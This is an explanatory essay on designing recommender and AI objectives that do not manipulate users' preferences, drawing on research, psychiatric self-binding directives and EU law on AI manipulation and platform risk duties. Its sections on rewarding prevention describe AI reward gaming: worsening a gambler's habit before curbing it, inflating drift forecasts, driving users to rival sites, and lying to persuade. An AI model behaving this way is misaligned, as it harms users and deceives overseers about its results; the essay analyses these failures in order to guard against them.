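The paper gives three ways for the designer to fill in those later preferences. A policy baseline simulates how they would develop under a default policy that the designer trusts. A state baseline uses a simple rule for how preferences usually change. The third way holds them fixed at their present value. In all three, the values must not depend on the action the recommender is considering, because the incentive would then return.

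The choice matters when the recommender plans ahead. Suppose it can sign Irene up today for one of two channels, each of which will send her one post per step for the next five steps. On a news channel, she would click on each post with probability 0.4, for 2 expected clicks in total. On an extremist channel, her probability of clicking equals her interest in extreme content, which starts at 0.2.

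| How the designer fills in her interest | Expected clicks on the extremist channel | Channel chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Natural drift, rising by 0.1 a step | 2.5 | Extremist |
| Rule for a typical user, rising by 0.02 a step | 1.3 | News |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 1.0 | News |

When natural drift is filled in, the recommender signs a moderate up for an extremist channel because it predicts she will soon want it. It has no incentive to radicalize her, but the subscription may still do so. Farquhar and colleagues regard a trusted policy as the most principled choice and the fixed value as a stopgap, but in this case the fixed value is safer.

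### The man in the river

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a small puzzle. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because most of the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing on the path, and his position is the delicate state. The agent can clear the path by pushing him into the river, which earns no reward in itself.

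The researchers also scored each agent by an "oracle" reward, which represents what the designer really wants and subtracts 11 for barging. The path-specific agent worked with the man's position held fixed.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way if the man is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

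The path-specific agent leaves the man alone because its objective evaluates every plan as if he stays on the path, so barging gains it nothing. But if he is already in the river, perhaps because the agent acted at random, the objective evaluates every plan as if he stays there. The short way is then worth 10, so the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues say we want this flexibility in many cases.

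This is not what we want if the man can't swim. Suppose the agent could also pull him out. A standard agent would gain nothing by rescuing him, since it would have to push him in again before taking the short way. The path-specific agent wouldn't plan to push him in again, because its objective treats the short way as clear even after a rescue. But it would gain nothing by rescuing him either, and if the rescue took any time while the ice cream melted, it would walk past. The oracle reward wouldn't penalize this, because it subtracts points for the push and not for leaving him in the water.

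A recommender trained in this way wouldn't set out to radicalize Irene, but if her brother radicalized her, it would serve her new tastes and make no attempt to bring her back. The example of Bob, from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, suggests that it could also prevent a recovery that would otherwise happen. In their model, a converted Bob returns to his original preferences if the recommender does nothing for a step. A path-specific recommender gets no credit for that recovery. It acts on the converted Bob's scores, which are 100 for conspiracy theories and −100 for doing nothing, so it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and he never recovers, even though it doesn't aim to keep him as he is.

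The paper's second experiment simulated ten types of users and ten types of articles. A set of neural networks recommended the articles, and the training procedure periodically replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked came back more often. The researchers treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate because they assumed that a platform may fairly win users by serving them well.

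All three ways of filling in preferences reduced drift by a similar amount, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. None changed how loyalty developed or meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each increased training time by less than 15 per cent. Some drift remained, as it did even when recommendations were random. The researchers offer no oracle reward here because, they say, they don't know what desirable behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

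The remaining drift is to be expected if preferences aren't stable. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, and in this simulation repetition strengthens their interest. Farquhar and colleagues raise the possibility that the content a user finds most interesting, given her present views, would also radicalize her. A recommender could then do serious damage just by accurately recommending what interests people, even with no incentive to change them.

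The method spares the designer from saying which direction is worse, but the designer still has to decide which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. The designer also has to draw a causal diagram of how those parts interact with everything else. Beyond a single step, experiments can't establish the effects that the objective requires, so the designer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Because the method removes every motive to change preferences, it also prevents the system from setting out to help.

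### Consent in advance

Irene herself could supply the label that a one-sided penalty needs. While she is still a moderate, she might ask the platform to slow any drift towards extremism and to keep doing so even if she later objects. The designer could then lift the penalty for lowering her interest in extremism and keep it for everything else.

Psychiatry has a similar arrangement. In a psychiatric advance directive, a patient records how she wants to be treated in a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, she also consents in advance to compulsory admission and treatment under conditions she specifies. People also call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges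 of self-binding directives*). Another paper with the same title, which compares three European countries, cites evidence that advance directives in general significantly reduce involuntary admissions.

Such a directive for Irene would have to specify what counts as the start of a slide, which methods the recommender may use and how long the permission lasts. She could even agree to methods she won't notice. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* mentions a writer who would readily sign a directive permitting doctors to medicate him covertly if he ever needed it. Secret changes to a feed are easier to defend if the user approved them beforehand, although she can no longer check whether the platform is keeping to the terms.

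The hard case is a user who withdraws her directive. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, later told it to forget the diet. Irene will probably cancel her directive too, since by then she will regard it as something her ignorant former self signed. The platform must then either obey her, so that the directive fails when she needs it most, or overrule an adult who knows what she wants.

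Psychiatrists justify overruling a patient partly by her loss of mental capacity, which is roughly the ability to make her own decisions about treatment. Directives are useful mainly for illnesses in which this ability comes and goes, such as bipolar disorder. A patient who refuses treatment during a manic episode may lack capacity, and she will probably regain it. Irene never lacks capacity, because even as an extremist she can understand information, weigh it and explain her choice, however bad. The psychiatric precedent therefore doesn't justify the platform in ignoring her.

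Addiction is a closer parallel, but the precedent there is weaker. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people have also proposed these contracts for substance use, to take effect when an addict wants to give in to a craving. The patient would most likely still be legally competent then, but the contract would hold her to her earlier decision anyway.

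Deciding when to intervene makes this harder. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main worry about using a directive for early intervention is how to be sure that the patient's capacity is already impaired. Early intervention by a recommender would raise the same worry, and harmful drift is also difficult to predict early.

One compromise is to let the user cancel after a delay. A gambler who asks a betting site to lift his ban at midnight may have changed his mind by the end of the week, so a week's delay protects him from a craving without overruling a settled decision. The delay would help Irene less, because an extremist conviction doesn't fade in a week. But it would give the recommender another week to show her other reporting and remind her what she wrote when she signed.

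Consent also gives the recommender something new to influence. If moderate users happen to be more engaging, exempting changes that make users moderate from the penalty gives the recommender an incentive to persuade people to sign and to keep them from cancelling. The designer should treat consent as delicate, in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and have something other than the recommender ask for it.

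The approaches treat Irene differently. In the table, the one-sided penalty and the consent arrangement keep the ordinary drift penalty for every other preference.

| Approach | What somebody must decide | Slowing her slide | Speeding it up | Blocking her interest in gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided penalty | Which direction is harmful | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Editor's feed as baseline | Where each preference should go | Smaller penalty than for inaction | Penalty | Depends on the editor |
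| Path-specific objective | What is delicate, and how it would change | No penalty, no motive | No penalty, no motive | No penalty, no motive |
| Advance consent | When the consent applies and how it ends | No penalty if she signed | Penalty | Penalty |

### Medical treatment in the EU AI Act

European law already contains an exemption of this kind. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whose text appears in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, bans certain harmful kinds of AI manipulation. The ban applies only when several conditions are all met. The AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision "that they would not have otherwise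 taken", and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The ban compares a person's decision with what they would otherwise have decided, which resembles a natural-drift baseline. Because the ban also requires harm, it works like a one-sided penalty. It does not cover a system that changes people's decisions for the better, even if the system's methods are covert.

The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Users may suffer some discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the benefit to their health, so the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm. The example doesn't mention consent. It depends on the judgment that smoking is a bad habit, which few people would dispute.

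The Act deals with medicine separately, in the preamble. Recital 29 says that the bans on manipulation and exploitation "should not affect lawful practices in the context of medical treatment" (European Commission, *Recital 29*). It mentions psychological treatment of a mental disease and physical rehabilitation. The treatment must follow the law and medical standards, such as explicit consent from the patient or her legal representative. Article 5(1)(a), which contains the ban on manipulation, has no medical exception. The Commission's guidelines repeat the exemption and treat explicit consent as a condition for using subliminal techniques in therapy, but the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that they are not binding.

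This exemption would cover a clinic's chatbot for depressed patients more easily than a recommender that slows Irene's slide. Her politics are not a disease and no medical standard describes how to treat them, so the platform would have to rely on the absence of significant harm. The guidelines give it some support, since they count radicalization among the harms that can be serious enough for the related ban on exploiting vulnerable people. But they also describe persuasion as open about its aims and manipulation as mostly covert, so a notice about her feed would be easier to defend than hidden posts. Other European law, including transparency rules for recommenders, still applies to practices the ban doesn't cover.

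The ban also concerns behaviour and decisions, whereas the drift penalty concerns what people want. While the Act was still a proposal, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) urged legislators in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to extend "behaviour" to include preferences, because preferences and behaviour affect each other. The adopted ban still refers only to behaviour. It might therefore be harder to apply to a recommender that gradually changed Irene's preferences without distorting an identifiable decision, although the recital does include harms that build up over time.

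A company could also try to stretch the exemption. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion EU AI Act*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says firms might describe ordinary products as therapeutic, or write therapeutic claims into their terms of service to justify manipulation. It adds that most mental health apps have had no clinical validation. If Irene's platform put a sentence about protecting users' well-being into its terms, she would accept it without reading it, and the platform could claim she had consented to any change it made in her politics. A directive she wrote herself, naming the drift she feared, would be much harder to misuse.

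## Rewarding prevention

An exemption gives a recommender no incentive to slow Irene's slide into extremism, even when the recommender could easily do so. A designer could reward prevention by raising the recommender's score when a harmful drift is smaller than it would have been without the recommender.

Lindner and colleagues support the general idea. They argue that designers should encourage good side effects, and that the possibility of a very good surprise deserves attention even if such surprises are unlikely. They describe a family of deviation measures from earlier work that can be adapted for this purpose:

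d = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

The actual state is s and the baseline is b. Each Vₓ is a way of valuing states, wₓ is its weight, and f determines how gains and losses count. For Irene, suppose the only V is the negative of her interest in extreme content. Natural drift takes that interest to 0.7, prevention holds it to 0.3, and amplification raises it to 0.9. Whether the designer penalizes, exempts or rewards prevention then depends only on f.

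| Choice of f | d under prevention | d under amplification | Prevention is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.4 | 0.2 | Penalized |
| Losses only, f(z) = max(z, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | Exempt |
| No change, f(z) = z | −0.4 | 0.2 | Rewarded |

The objective subtracts λd, so a negative d adds to the score. If keeping Irene moderate reduces engagement by k, prevention scores higher than doing nothing when 0.4λ is greater than k. A designer can therefore get the recommender to prevent drift by raising λ, which was impossible under the ordinary penalty unless prevention itself increased clicks. The same λ also discourages amplification. However, this reward encourages other behaviour too, some of it harmful.

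### Overshoot

The reward is the baseline value of Irene's interest, 0.7, minus its actual value. Holding her interest at 0.3 earns 0.4, but driving it down to 0 earns 0.7. The recommender would therefore gain by removing even the 0.2 she started with, which may have been no more than reading an occasional article about a radical but lawful party.

This happens because her natural drift is fixed at 0.7, whatever the recommender does. That number affects the size of the reward but not which action earns the most. The formula therefore rewards the recommender for lowering her interest as far as possible, not just for preventing harmful drift. The incentive is the same for a user in no danger. If his interest would have stayed at 0.2 for life, driving it to 0 still earns 0.2.

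A designer can cap the reward at the starting point, so that it becomes 0.7 − max(actual interest, 0.2). The recommender can then earn at most 0.5, and it gains nothing by pushing Irene's interest below 0.2.

But the cap also makes Irene's old preference the highest-scoring outcome. Suppose the platform's classifier wrongly counts an anti-corruption movement as extremist, and Irene would have joined it after careful thought. The recommender earns the full 0.5 for keeping her preference unchanged. An exemption would have allowed this mistake without necessarily giving the recommender an incentive to make it. The reward creates that incentive with every user who takes an interest in the movement.

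The cap also fails people who start in a bad state. Charlie, the user of a therapy chatbot, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Suppose his attachment to them starts at 0.6 and would naturally fall to 0.3. If the chatbot lets him recover, the capped reward is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If it keeps him at 0.6, the reward is also −0.3, so the reward gives the chatbot no incentive to let him recover.

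Setting the cap at the lower of the starting point and the natural course solves this. The chatbot then scores 0 if Charlie recovers and −0.3 if he doesn't. It still earns nothing for helping him get further than he would have alone, though that help is presumably why he is using it.

### Raising the danger first

An AI that is rewarded for prevention can get more reward when there is more to prevent. Suppose a betting site's AI system can affect how many hours a week a customer gambles. He starts at 1 hour, and if the AI does nothing, his hours grow by half at each step. The designer uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so the AI's reward at each step is the hours he would have gambled if it had done nothing at that step, minus the hours he actually gambled.

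If the AI holds him at 1 hour, it earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 at each step, or 2.5 over five steps. If it instead pushes him to 2 hours at the first step, it loses 0.5, because he would otherwise have gambled only 1.5. From 2 hours he would naturally go to 3, so holding him at 2 earns 1 at each of the remaining four steps. The AI's net reward is 3.5, and he gambles twice as much as he would if it had held him at 1.

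| What the AI does | Hours after each step | Stepwise reward | Reward with initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds him at 1 hour | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 14.8 |
| Pushes him to 2 hours and holds him there | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Pushes him to 2 hours, then returns him to 1 at the end | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

In the last row, the customer gambles as much at the end as he did at the start. An auditor who compared only his first and last weeks would conclude that the AI had kept his gambling from ever growing, as in the first row.

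If hₜ is the number of hours after step t, the stepwise rewards over T steps add up to

½(h₀ + h₁ + … + hₜ₌T₋₁) + h₀ − hₜ₌T.

The AI therefore earns half an hour's reward for each hour the customer was gambling at the start of each step, plus any overall reduction in his hours. If it raises his gambling to x hours in the first step and keeps it there, it earns 1.5 + x, so it earns more by making his habit worse.

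The trick works only if the drift grows with the preference. In the examples where Irene's interest rises by a steady 0.1 a step, keeping it constant earns 0.1 whatever its level, and pushing it up first only loses reward. Addiction is probably more like the gambling example, since people who already gamble a lot have more losses to chase.

The initial inaction baseline removes the AI's motive to increase this customer's gambling. The AI can't change his baseline of 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and then 7.6 hours, so every hour it adds to his gambling takes an hour off its reward. Under the two-sided drift penalty, this baseline gave a recommender a reason to push Irene back towards extremism after helping her, but if the reward were given at every step, pushing her back would reduce it.

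The designer must still start the baseline before the AI has had any influence. If the site measured each new version of the AI from the customer's current habits, the baseline for each version would include hours added by the previous one. The initial baseline also becomes less plausible over time. If the customer's gambling grew by half at each step, after 13 steps he would be gambling for 195 hours a week, which is more hours than a week contains. His habit would level off at some point, and the reward depends on the assumed timing.

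### Inflated forecasts

If the AI supplies that assumption itself, it can get a higher reward by predicting worse drift. After five steps of holding the gambler at 1 hour, the reward for the final step is 7.6 − 1 = 6.6. If the AI predicts growth of 60 per cent a step instead of 50, the baseline rises from 7.6 to 10.5 and the reward rises to 9.5, although the AI has done nothing more for him. If the designer trains the AI's forecasts on the same reward as its actions, training will favour forecasts that are too high, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

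Users who were never in danger are the easiest source of reward. If someone's interest in extreme content would have stayed at 0.2 but the forecast is 0.7, the recommender earns a reward of 0.5 for leaving him alone. Nobody will observe the predicted increase, and his still-low interest will look like evidence that the recommender prevented it.

An independent forecaster would help. The designer could train it only for accuracy, test it on users whom the recommender had left alone, and give its builders no share in the reward. But the recommender could still influence the forecaster's evidence by showing Irene a few extremist posts in her first week, making her clicks resemble those of people who later drifted toward extremism. The forecaster should therefore rely on data from before the recommender started, though those data will become less informative as her life changes.

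A randomized comparison group makes individual forecasts unnecessary. The platform flags users who seem in danger, then helps a randomly chosen subset of them. The reward is the average interest of the flagged users who didn't receive help minus the average of those who did. Flagging contented users now earns no reward, because their interest doesn't rise in either group.

The lottery works much better among flagged users than among everyone. Suppose interest in extreme content has a standard deviation of 0.2, a slide adds 0.5 to it, and one user in 1,000 is sliding. Preventing every slide lowers the average by only 0.0005. With 10,000 users in each group, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.003, so the effect would be too small to detect. Among users flagged by the detector described earlier, about 2 per cent are sliding, so preventing every slide lowers the average by about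 0.01, more than three times the typical chance difference.

The recommender must not control the comparison group's feed, or it could earn reward by making those users worse. Even with separate feeds, the groups can affect each other. If Irene receives help and then argues with her brother, who is in the comparison group, he may become more moderate too, which would shrink the measured benefit. Assigning whole circles of friends to the same group would reduce this problem but require more users. The platform would also be withholding help from people it had flagged, which becomes harder to defend once there is good evidence that the help works.

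### Influence that every self accepts

These safeguards make it harder for a recommender to earn rewards dishonestly, but someone still has to decide which drifts deserve a reward. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proposed an objective that avoids this decision by permitting influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that a policy π can be expected to produce when the person's cognitive state θ supplies the scores for every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

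EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. In other words, no version of the person may consider the policy worse than inaction.

Inaction always passes this test, so Carroll and colleagues also require the system to choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass. This means that no other passing policy is better for some version of the person and at least as good for all the others. They call the combined objective ParetoUD. If every version of a person would be better off with help, the system can't do nothing.

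For example, suppose a man is about to start smoking and would come to hate it. As a non-smoker, he scores a life of smoking at −5 and a smoke-free life at 5. As an unhappy smoker, he would score them at −2 and 4. Both versions of him prefer a smoke-free life, so the AI may prevent the addiction, and must do so if it has no better option.

Irene's case fails the test. Her moderate self prefers prevention, but her extremist self would score an extremist life at 10 and a moderate one at, say, 2. She will become an extremist if the AI does nothing, so her extremist self is reachable and can veto prevention, even though that self would never exist if prevention worked. A contented smoker could block help in the same way.

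ParetoUD has one advantage over weighing a person's different selves against each other. Each self compares the policy only with inaction, on its own scale, so a fanatical Irene gains nothing by exaggerating how much she loves the movement. But even a slight preference for inaction is enough for her to block the policy.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only policy that passes. In Bob's case, each conspiracy theory the recommender shows him leaves his original self 110 worse off than inaction would, so showing even one fails the test. They suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build it. Where preferences change, they see a difficult choice between adding value conservatively, with a bias towards inaction, and making contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable.

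A designer who chose ParetoUD for politics would give up on preventing most contented extremism. The recommender could still tell Irene that six accounts supply most of her feed, if both her moderate and extremist selves would want to know.

### Goals the user set

A gambler's own goal can be a simpler target. Suppose he asks a betting site to keep him to 5 hours a week, and the site's AI earns a reward for each week he stays within that limit. This reward doesn't depend on what he would have done without the AI. The AI therefore gains nothing by inflating a forecast, raising his hours first, or pushing him down to zero.

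However, the AI could gain by persuading him to choose an easier goal, such as a limit of 20 hours. Something other than the AI should therefore ask him to choose, as with advance consent.

The AI could also earn the reward by making the site so unpleasant that he gambles somewhere else. His recorded hours would fall while his total hours stayed the same or rose. A single site can't detect this without information from its competitors, which is a reason to ask him now and then how much he gambles overall.

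### Limits on means

Irene might become more moderate because a chatbot showed her reliable crime figures or because it lied to her about the movement. A reward based only on her final interest in extreme content would be the same either way. Carroll and colleagues point out a related gap in their model, which can represent a person's preferences about influence only indirectly. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another, which might better capture whether influence is legitimate and respects a person's autonomy.

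A more practical approach is to restrict what the AI may do to earn the reward. The AI could provide information, such as the notice about Irene's feed, or impose a short delay, such as the one on a gambler's deposit. Both leave the final decision to the user. The designer would rule out lying, making threats and secretly hiding a relative's posts.

These limits should be prohibitions rather than penalties. Suppose accurate information would lower Irene's interest by 0.1 and a false story would lower it by 0.3. If the penalty for lying is c, the chatbot will lie whenever 0.2λ exceeds c. A designer who raises λ to compensate for lost engagement may pass that point without noticing.

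A prohibition is easier to enforce on a recommender that chooses from a fixed list of notices and delays than on a chatbot that writes its own messages. Someone has to check the chatbot's claims, because the reward won't filter out false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A feed could also mislead Irene without a false statement, by showing her every crime committed by a member of the movement and nothing else about it. The rules would therefore have to cover which facts are shown as well as whether they are accurate. Telling her what the recommender is doing and why would at least let her object.

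Restricting the means also makes the other mistakes less serious. If the platform wrongly classifies the anti-corruption movement as extremist, a truthful notice will probably do Irene little harm, whereas a campaign of lies could keep her from something she would have valued.

### Duties to reduce risk

The law can require a platform to reduce harm without paying it for each reduction. Articles 34 and 35 of the EU Digital Services Act (DSA) require the largest online platforms and search engines to identify and assess the risks that arise from the design and use of their services (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*). Article 34 requires them to consider how their recommenders influence these risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks.

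This duty has a different baseline from the drift penalty. Irene's slide on a plain feed is natural drift, but her brother is using the platform to cause it, so the risk might still fall under the duty if regulators treated this kind of radicalization as a systemic risk.

A duty also creates different incentives from a reward. A company under a duty has no reason to push users past their starting points, since it earns nothing extra for doing so. But it has a reason to understate the original danger, while an AI rewarded for prevention has a reason to overstate it, so someone else has to check the estimate in both cases.

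The European Commission did so in its case against the online marketplace Temu, issuing preliminary findings in July 2025 and fining the company €200 million in May 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*, Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online retail and underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that an independent organization bought products from the site and found that a very high percentage of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, not its current systems.

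In July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* explains that the company had relied on a single number that didn't measure whether illegal listings were appearing or coming back in altered form. It had also overlooked how its recommender and advertising systems promoted illegal products. Both fines concerned goods, which can be tested against existing legal standards, such as those for charger safety, but there is no equivalent test for Irene's opinions.

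The European Commission's cases about social media are closer to hers, although the findings are still preliminary. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, a November 2026 announcement, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which TikTok recommends more of one type of video the more someone interacts with it. The Commission is concerned about repeated videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Its concern is amplification, since the user's interest may have existed before TikTok strengthened it.

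Isola argues that a measure against rabbit holes is effective only if it reduces how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. TikTok's report rates the risk after safeguards as medium, but supports this partly with the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The safeguard against repetition deals with videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't show whether someone is still receiving a fifth video on the same theme.

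Her standard could also improve a reward for prevention. A platform can count harmful sequences of recommendations without estimating what a user would have wanted without AI. It would then reward the recommender for breaking up those sequences, not for changing Irene's politics. This is a weaker target, because a user who sees fewer harmful posts won't necessarily change her mind. Kalra's random feed, for example, reduced exposure to toxic posts but had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

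The Commission's suggested remedies mostly limit how TikTok can hold people's attention. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the feed gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on those requests, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that an earlier preliminary finding on addictive design, from February 2026, suggested phasing out the endless scroll and introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU* that the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July.

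These remedies would make it easier for users to stop or to ask for something else, so they resemble the delays and user-set goals described above. None requires a platform to persuade anyone. In a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok called the Commission's claims in November "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

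Less than a week later, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament objected that this puts too much of the burden on users. Kathleen Van Brempt says in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that the apps are designed to undermine the choice that the switch depends on. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly agrees to them. That would protect compulsive users who never open the settings, without requiring a platform to predict which users are compulsive.
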